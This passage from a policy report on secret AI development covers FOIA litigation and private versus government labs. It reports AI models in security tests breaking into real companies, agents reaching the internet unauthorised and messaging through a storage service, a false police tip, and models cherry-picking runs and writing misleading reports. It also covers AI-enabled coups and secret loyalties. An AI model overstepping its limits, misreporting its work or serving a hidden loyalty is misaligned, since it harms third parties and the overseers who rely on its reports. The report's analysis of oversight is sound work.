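On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies, including the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws. The cyber director's office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to do the search.

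In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, Protect Democracy asked a federal court in Washington to speed up the release of the rules the government now uses to govern advanced AI. It said the government was applying them without any apparent authority from Congress. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group calls for rigorous safety tests of advanced models but says the public should not have to simply trust that the administration is acting in good faith.

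Its lawyers asked for an immediate order because they thought later disclosure would be too late. In the Protect Democracy brief, they argued that the framework's rules were being applied to each new model released under it before anyone could examine them. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Congress was deciding whether to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks without knowing the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that depended on that law. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), the editor of Tech Policy Press supported the motion by describing how the secrecy was hampering journalism.

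The White House science office handed over the first documents surprisingly fast, releasing 132 pages by 15 September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all the text blacked out. He learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

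That same day, in a report it filed jointly with the government, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the records on legal authority. The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

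The government provided an index that briefly describes each record and gives the grounds for withholding it. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for national security, for confidential advice within the government, and for information protected by another law, the same 2015 statute that Congress had been debating. Another 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The government said it had derived these names from confidential customer lists. The index includes no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

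In the index, the messages about trusted partners start on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were already approving organizations for early access before they had finished the rules. They also seem to have changed how they treated the framework itself. In August a White House official spoke of it as unclassified, but in October officials claimed the exemption for classified records. The classification rules let officials classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision.

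The last of the 30 records is a draft of the executive order from 24 May. It discusses what legal authority the cyber director's office had. The government cited this draft as its only record on the legal basis for both programs and withheld it as confidential advice. Voters can read the final order but not the legal reasoning behind it, much as with the phone records program.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported the letter on 6 November. A judge could still read the seven pages privately and order the government to release some of them. The case was only two months old, so it is weak evidence of what a court will finally decide. But after three months, the public had obtained only the framework's title, date and length under the law.

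### Two rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic got an answer from the courts much sooner, because it knew what the government had done to it and could easily show harm. After the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, the company challenged two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech and, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), struck it down. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

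The two rulings do not formally contradict each other, since the courts applied different laws, but their implications for AI companies are very different. The California ruling suggests that a company can publicly refuse the government's terms without losing its business as punishment. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Every AI developer can influence the models it trains, so the same argument could succeed against any company that disagreed with the Pentagon, and could perhaps support the government building its own models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

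## How private AI companies compare

Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in open court partly because it was a private company with customers to lose. But AI companies also keep many secrets, and a nationalized project would replace those companies, not a laboratory that publishes everything.

### What a company may lawfully hide

A company's most important secret is often its best model. American companies can generally train a model, use it internally for months and never announce it. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in such internal use, but it exempts those summaries from the public records law. Outsiders may learn of such a model only when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes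 much of the activity to an "internal-only research model" that it never intended to release.

Companies can also keep training methods, data and test results as trade secrets. US law protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. The protection has no time limit, so a company can lawfully keep a test result secret for longer than the 25 years that officials can normally keep one secret.

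AI companies usually make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and some agreements have also barred criticism of the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Within days, OpenAI dropped the requirement and said it would not take anyone's shares.

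### Who can make trouble for a company

OpenAI could threaten to take Kokotajlo's money, but it could not send him to prison. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors generally have to show that the thief meant someone to profit, and that would not describe an engineer who told a reporter about a failed safety test. An engineer with a security clearance on a nationalized project could go to prison under the Espionage Act for telling a reporter the same thing. Even after resigning, she would have to keep the project's secrets for life.

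A private AI company's customers can complain publicly and take their business elsewhere. In June 2026, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" for putting hidden limits on what its new model, Claude Fable 5, could do. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the company's retreat within days of the model's release. Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Only officials and contractors would use a classified model, and they could not complain publicly. But private customers also cannot test models that a company keeps for internal use.

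Investors can sell their shares or sue a company that misleads them about its risks. But they may care more about profits than safety, and at Meta they cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg because he controls a majority of the votes.

State officials can investigate a company without federal permission. About five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) mentions a private lawsuit over the same incident. Alabama could do much less about a federal laboratory, because federal agencies are generally immune from state subpoenas. A private company also cannot use the discretionary function exception that defeated the claims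 of Nevada's fallout victims, although a government contractor might share some of the government's protection.

### Who told the public in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how these pressures work. In most of them, a company was testing how well its model could hack, and the model attacked a real organization instead of a simulated one.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to their test. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face published an account of an attack by autonomous AI agents on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. By then OpenAI would have found it very hard to stay silent, because Hugging Face was already talking to the press.

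If the agents had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have published its account on 16 July, but the explanation given on 21 July might not have come for years.

OpenAI took longer to tell the public about the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a software storage service as a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The public began to hear about these events in August. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Evidently, a company can lose track of a danger even if it doesn't officially compartmentalize information.

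Anthropic began checking its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic told its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, and contacted the victims on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Nobody outside Anthropic was pressing it about these break-ins, so its disclosure was the most voluntary of the group, although OpenAI's example clearly prompted the search.

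The search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and disclosed it on 9 September.

Google and Meta said less. Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular was running. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this in September, and Google confirmed it on a Friday (18 September), according to a press report quoted in Willison (2026). The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google "kept it quiet for months". The date Google found out is not public, so it may not have known for all of that time.

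The Information reported Meta's incident in an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement "very brief and vague". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta would publish a full retrospective after investigating.

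In a different kind of error, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July through their web page about unsolved murders. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never saw it. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

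Anthropic's models had also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and the rest in August. The company told the department on 8 October. An official then described the applications to Axios, which published the details in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the same day but did not name any of the agencies. It said that naming the organizations could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked for anonymity.

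| Incident | Event | Company found it | Public confirmation | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, three other break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | Not public | 18 September | A newspaper |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | The victim |
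| Meta, one company | Not public | Not public | 5 August | A news site |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Police and Anthropic |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October | A State Department official |

### What the delays show

No federal rule seems to have required these disclosures. In a letter to Meta in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal "disclosure obligations" for tests of the most advanced models, which suggests that none existed. California's 2025 law requires companies to report some incidents to the state, but mostly those involving deaths, injuries or a greater risk of catastrophe, so the disclosed incidents probably fell below its threshold.

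The White House changed its position on 9 October, after Anthropic reported the misuse of government websites. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the group did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

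Where both dates are known, companies usually took longer to notice an incident than to disclose it afterward. Anthropic published within a week of finding the three break-ins, but by then the oldest was more than two months old. A government laboratory would have the same difficulty noticing what its models had done, and classification would then delay disclosure further.

The total delays ranged from about ten days to eight months, compared with a median disclosure lag of about 25 years for the government practices examined earlier. The comparison is biased in the companies' favor, because it covers only incidents that came out within the year. Those incidents also did little harm, and a company might be much less open about a failure that could bankrupt it. American tobacco companies hid their internal research on smoking and cancer for about three decades, until leaks and lawsuits exposed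 it in the 1990s. Outside scientists had shown long before then that smoking caused cancer, because anyone could study cigarettes. They can similarly test an AI model that is on sale, but not one that a company uses only internally.

A quick disclosure can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described break-ins by its models as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in their behavior, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation on 9 September, after further experiments suggested that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic published the full record of one break-in so that outsiders could check the analysis, and agreed to let METR question its employees about confidential matters.

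Anthropic had to correct another safety claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original estimate had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rated the models' answers, a mistake that nobody outside the company could easily have found.

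### One project or several

A government project that absorbed every leading AI company would end competition among them and remove their private shareholders. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. Their main worry is that the merger would concentrate power.

A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its malpractice. OpenAI's engineers can often recognize a misleading claim about a Google model, and their employer could gain from pointing it out. If both companies' engineers worked for one project, that motive would largely disappear. The public would also probably get less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better models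 sooner and more cheaply. The project would be closer to the executive, because a President can involve himself in one project much more closely than in five. Hadshar and Davidson fear that these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

The government could build in some protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But officials could drop these protections whenever they liked, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers to its competitors.

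Hadshar and Davidson are less sure how a merger would affect racing. Companies afraid of losing to one another may neglect safety, and a single project would remove much of that pressure. But competition also encourages companies to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could restrain the worst of the racing. Combining the West's computing power might increase its lead over China and give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. China might centralize its own work in response, though, and a large bureaucracy could waste the West's advantage.

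It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would probably have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defenses, but it would attract more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing would do more to protect AI from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal it and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

They call their work a "rough research note" and say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Most of their argument depends on the number of projects rather than on who owns them. A private company that bought all its rivals would create many of the same dangers, and a government laboratory that operated alongside private ones would avoid some of them.

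The 2026 incidents only partly support the point about expert outsiders. Anthropic looked for break-ins because a rival had disclosed one. But it was a victim and reporters, not competitors, who exposed incidents before a company had admitted them.

### Too few people checking

Kokotajlo objects to secrecy regardless of who owns the lab. In his April 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that when a developer trains AGI in secret, too few people check whether it is safe. If only a small group can see the evidence, they may all make the same mistake without noticing, and managers who want to go ahead may be pressuring them.

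Anthropic's revision of its explanation for the break-ins fits this worry, since the first version was too favorable to its models. But Anthropic's own staff did most of the work that corrected it, when METR's investigation had barely begun, so a capable internal team can sometimes find its own mistakes.

Kokotajlo's argument counts against a company that keeps its AGI to itself almost as much as against the state, but a company could bring in more people more easily. Anthropic could invite METR by signing an agreement, whereas a classified project would first have to get security clearances for the reviewers and would probably have to turn away many foreign experts.

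### What the state can offer

The public doesn't elect a company's chief executive, and a board with the legal power to remove one may be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after employees and investors protested. Voters can remove the politicians who run a government laboratory, Congress's auditors can examine its accounts, and anyone can request its records. The Constitution also restrains the government more than companies, so a public laboratory would generally have to respect its critics' freedom of speech, while a private employer can often dismiss employees who criticize it. The power to subpoena officials is a weaker advantage of public control, because companies can also receive subpoenas, as OpenAI did.

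Public bodies can also admit embarrassing mistakes. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so the report exposed a weakness in its methods as well as in the model.

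A classified laboratory would lose much of this advantage. Its auditors would need clearances and might have to keep their findings secret, the Freedom of Information Act would exempt its properly classified records, and voters could not punish mistakes they never heard about. A new president could still dismiss the managers, and a congressional committee that knew enough could still cut the laboratory's funding. Voters and legislators have no such powers over a private company's executives. But using these powers depends on officials reporting what went wrong, whereas Hugging Face could disclose a break-in to its systems without anyone's permission.

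A private company working under a classified contract could combine the weaknesses of private companies and government projects. Voters could not remove its executives, and its staff could not publicly discuss their classified work. Aschenbrenner's plan and the US-China Commission's plan would both rely on companies in roughly this way.

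## Whether correction would come soon enough for AI

Exposing an AI laboratory's mistakes does the most good while they can still be undone, whoever owns the laboratory. According to the sixth step of the argument, the harm from AI may be complete before any correction comes. Whether that happens depends on how long a dangerous project takes to do irreversible harm and how long it takes to stop the project or bring it under effective law. Nobody knows either length of time for AI, but simple arithmetic shows how quick the correction would have to be.

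### A race between harm and correction

Suppose that irreversible harm and correction both arrive at random and at constant rates, as radioactive decays do. If the harm has not happened yet, it is as likely to happen next month as it was this month, and the same goes for correction. Let H be the mean time to irreversible harm and C the mean correction lag, both in years from the start of the dangerous practice. The harm then has a rate of 1/H a year and correction has a rate of 1/C. The chance that correction comes first is its share of the combined rate:

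P(correction first) = (1/C) / (1/C + 1/H) = H / (H + C)

If H is three years and C is 12 years, the chance is 3/15, or 20%. If C is six months instead, the chance is 3/3.5, or 86%.

These inputs are illustrative. Three years is a guess for a project making rapid progress. Twelve years is between the historical programs' median correction lag and the 14 years that bulk collection of phone records lasted. Six months is slightly less time than Congress took over Angola, and it may be optimistic for AI, since Anthropic took longer than that just to notice one of its models' break-ins.

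| Mean time to irreversible harm | Correction takes 6 months | Correction takes 2 years | Correction takes 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 3 years | 86% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 years | 95% | 83% | 45% |

If correction and harm take the same time on average, correction has an even chance of coming first. For a 90% chance, correction has to be nine times as fast, which means an average of four months if the harm takes three years.

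Assuming constant rates simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out a good deal. An AI system too weak to escape its operators poses almost no risk of escaping, but that risk could rise steeply within months of a breakthrough. Correction also tends to come in two stages, because outsiders have to learn of a practice before they can end it. If the 12 years consist of ten years of secrecy and two of political effort to end the practice, the chance that both stages finish before the harm occurs is 3/13 × 3/5, or about 14%.

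The formula also treats the two events as independent, which they probably aren't. A small accident can lead to an inquiry, as the dead sheep near Dugway did, and that would improve the odds of correction coming soon enough, but a large enough disaster would prevent an inquiry.

Finally, a constant rate implies that the harm is certain to happen eventually if nobody intervenes, which many researchers would reject. But even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has a strong reason to care about the lag. If there is only a one in ten chance that the project is of the kind that leads to irreversible harm, and H is three years, the chance of disaster before correction is 8% if correction takes 12 years and about 1.4% if it takes six months.

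### What a late inquiry can repair

The mildest harm is that the project wastes money or builds poor AI. Even a late inquiry can correct most of this. When Kennedy canceled the nuclear-powered bomber, the country was poorer but otherwise much as before. An AI project would cost far more, and a country that believed it was in a race might also regret the lost time. But new managers could still try a different approach, so even a very long delay in correcting this kind of harm would waste only money and time.

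Unlawful surveillance is harder to correct. A court can order an agency to stop, delete its files and pay the victims, but it cannot make officials forget what they read or give someone back a career. AI could increase the damage by letting an agency read far more than its staff could. In the 1970s the NSA needed people to review the telegrams that its computers picked out, whereas a language model could read everyone's messages and summarize each person's politics. If the agency had trained a model on those messages, deleting the files might not be enough, because the model could have memorized some of the messages. Most victims would still benefit from a correction that came ten years late, but not if officials had used the information in the meantime to keep their opponents out of power.

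Whether correction would come soon enough varies more for thefts and accidents. An inquiry cannot recover stolen model weights, since the thief can make any number of copies, though the weights lose value as better models appear. Discovering a theft late can achieve little. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, confessed in January 1950, five months after it had tested its own bomb. After an accident, how much can be corrected depends largely on what the AI damaged. After the break-ins of 2026, companies could warn the victims and repair the systems. If an AI system helped somebody release a dangerous virus, an inquiry could not undo the deaths, but it might prevent a second release.

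After a permanent loss of control over AI or a lasting seizure of power, an inquiry could not repair the damage, and probably nobody would be free to hold one. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control as high both for a US national project and for the present arrangement, in which private companies compete under light regulation. They think a national project would carry a greater risk of war and lasting dictatorship but would be better at keeping AI from criminals and terrorists. If they are right, nationalization would not create the danger of losing control, but classification could hide the warning signs from people who might otherwise act on them.

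The formula therefore matters most for the last category and for the worst accidents.

### How fast AI research is moving

How soon these harms could happen depends largely on how quickly AI systems become more capable, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this forecast with approval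 and points out that other methods give similar dates. But half a year of data is weak support for the forecast.

Better evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

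Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the investigators ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

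So far the gain comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. Globaia notes in its summary of the findings that AI working alone could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

To double the pace of progress, researchers have to work more than twice as fast, because they still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood Research guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had suggested a much higher figure. If Redwood's is right, AI may already have increased the effective speed of Anthropic's researchers severalfold.

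Another measure is the length of the tasks AI can reliably finish alone, counted in the time a person would need. METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months and later about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Congress restricted open-air nerve agent tests 20 months after the accident at Dugway, one of the quickest corrections on record. At the faster rate, task length would double five times in 20 months, so legislators who moved that quickly on AI would be regulating systems that could handle tasks 32 times as long as the systems that had alarmed them could.

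Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the information METR had found most useful for its conclusions about risk, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, but the reviewers of a classified project might not be free to do either.

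This makes H hard to estimate even roughly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely fast, may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also observes that almost all the evidence about automated research comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Voters deciding how much secrecy to allow would not know how much time they had.

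### Sixty days between models

Some AI developers now want to slow down, though the delays they discuss are short compared with government inquiries. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. One of these limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a leading model and using it to help develop the next. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed some training.

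Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

The proposed wait would slow progress less than one might expect, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay using a mathematical model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

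Such a delay would hardly change the chance that correction comes before harm. If H rises from three years to three years and four months, while correction still takes 12 years, that chance increases from 20% to 22%. In his earlier essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Two more years would raise the chance to 29%. If H stayed at three years, cutting the correction lag from 12 years to two would raise it to 60%.

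A waiting period could do more good if people used it to look for problems. The whistleblower complaint about President Trump and Ukraine took about six weeks to become public, so a determined insider might just manage to alert the public within one 60-day wait, but two weeks would almost certainly be too short.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day promise is barely worth discussing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a motorist in thick fog near a cliff who slows down very slightly when he ought to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more polite but also thinks the plan is inadequate. He works at the AI Futures Project, which believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter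 than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. If Lifland is right, even a prompt correction might not be enough. Congress could expose a reckless government project and impose good rules on it within months, but the research needed to make it safe would still take years.

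### Reasons to expect more time

AI has done much worse when researchers asked it to come up with the new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Neither model had seen the paper on the human method, which lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

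On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method did not help. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper also fell short of its result, so both thinking of an idea and carrying it out seem to be difficult for them.

Both models' write-ups were misleading. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which makes a useless method look better than it is. Fable 5 wrote during its work that it was repeating the runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's staff caught this because they read the records and checked every result. A secret laboratory that relied on AI for most of its research would need people to do the same checks, and it would have fewer people to do them.

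This test covered one invention, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released better models since. Its result is also compatible with METR's findings, because an AI assistant can double a team's pace by writing code and running experiments without having an original idea. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but describe its progress as "exceptionally fast".

Epoch got a similar result when it tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average. They note that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

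In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that when AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on the technology itself. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years.

Their argument is more reassuring about some harms than others. A hospital that wants to use AI has to retrain its staff, buy software and satisfy regulators, which gives everyone time to notice problems. A secret laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one can skip most of this. Slow institutions would therefore do little to prevent the laboratory from losing control of a system during internal use. They would protect better against a seizure of power, because the plotters would first need the army, the police or other agencies to adopt the AI, and armed forces often take years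 to adopt new equipment.

### When the product works against its overseers

This report has so far treated C as a property of the political system, which the laboratory cannot change. But the project would build tools that could lengthen the lag. Officials could use AI to hide the project's failures, which an air force cannot do with a failed bomber.

The project would already have fewer human insiders, and managers could use an AI system to read every message employees send and identify who was likely to talk to a reporter. Officials could also use it to persuade the legislators who are supposed to supervise them. For example, it could prepare a different briefing for each legislator, based on everything that person had said in public, and produce thousands of letters that seemed to come from voters.

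The greatest change may be that AI systems would carry out orders instead of officials. In March 2004 President Bush modified a secret surveillance program within days because senior Justice Department officials were ready to resign. An AI system doing the same legal work could not resign. Its developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but they could also train it to always obey the president.

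Overseers could use AI too. Congress's auditors might search a project's logs far more thoroughly than any human team could, and reporters could do the same with leaked files. Whether this offsets the government's advantage depends on how much better its private model is than those on sale. Auditors would have nearly equal tools if the gap were a few months, but not if a classified project were years ahead.

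Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They point out that people who seized power have historically needed many helpers, who could refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one leader. Developers might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but later acted for whoever it was secretly loyal to. A few people might also gain sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

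A head of state could openly order the armed forces to use AI that obeyed him personally. The greater danger of secret loyalties comes from the people who train the models, whether they work for a company or the government. Classification would help them hide such loyalties, because fewer outsiders could examine a system's training before the armed forces began to use it.

South Korea shows how much human refusal can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got into the building anyway, some by climbing fences, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after he had declared it. Before dawn, he agreed to lift it. Many of the soldiers had been reluctant to use force, and crowds outside had obstructed them. Machines that followed every order might have kept the members out. This was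 the quickest correction of the historical cases in this report, and it depended on Yoon announcing martial law publicly as well as on the troops' hesitation.

The same night also supports an objection to the coup argument. No army can yet police a capital city with AI alone, and a plotter who depended on unreliable systems would be taking an enormous risk. A coup in an established democracy would also require many institutions to fail together, and generals have their own reasons to oppose machines that obey only the president. Davidson and his colleagues are writing about AI much more capable than today's, so this objection mostly concerns when such a coup would become possible. If the armed forces adopt such systems slowly and in public, legislators will have years to set conditions.

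Another objection is that the plotters might not end up in charge. In an online discussion of the report, one participant argued that anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with a lot of power and could not easily use people to control it. A coup would therefore make it easier for a disobedient AI to seize power. If so, the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of people seizing power with it are less separate than they look, and a leader who understood the danger might be deterred from attempting a coup.

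It is also unclear whether private ownership would be safer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that its author calls work in progress, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI quickly went on to build superintelligence. The project might automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from building the same thing, which would effectively make it a world government. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. Nobody inside the country has that power over a government's project, although foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips.

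The note nevertheless tentatively concludes that this scenario is a reason to prefer a government-led project, because companies did not design their boards to govern a country and a private AGI might just obey the chief executive. The note also predicts that the government would take over a private project anyway once the project became powerful enough, probably in a hurry. However, its case for a government-led project assumes democratic control, and much of that control would be gone if voters and most legislators could not examine the project.

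### Whether nuclear weapons posed the same problem

Since at least the 1950s, nuclear weapons have been able to do irreversible harm faster than any parliament could react. If faulty radar had started a nuclear war, a later inquiry would have been of little use. Dahl and Scarry both worried about this danger long before anyone proposed a government AGI project.

In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and end all life. They correctly calculated that it could not. The public knew nothing about the question and had no part in the decision to go ahead.

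The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons program after the war, got a different calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, it tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The crew brought the news to Japan within two weeks of the test, but a treaty didn't ban tests in the atmosphere until nine years later. If the wartime physicists had been as wrong about the nitrogen, disclosing the error afterward could not have helped.

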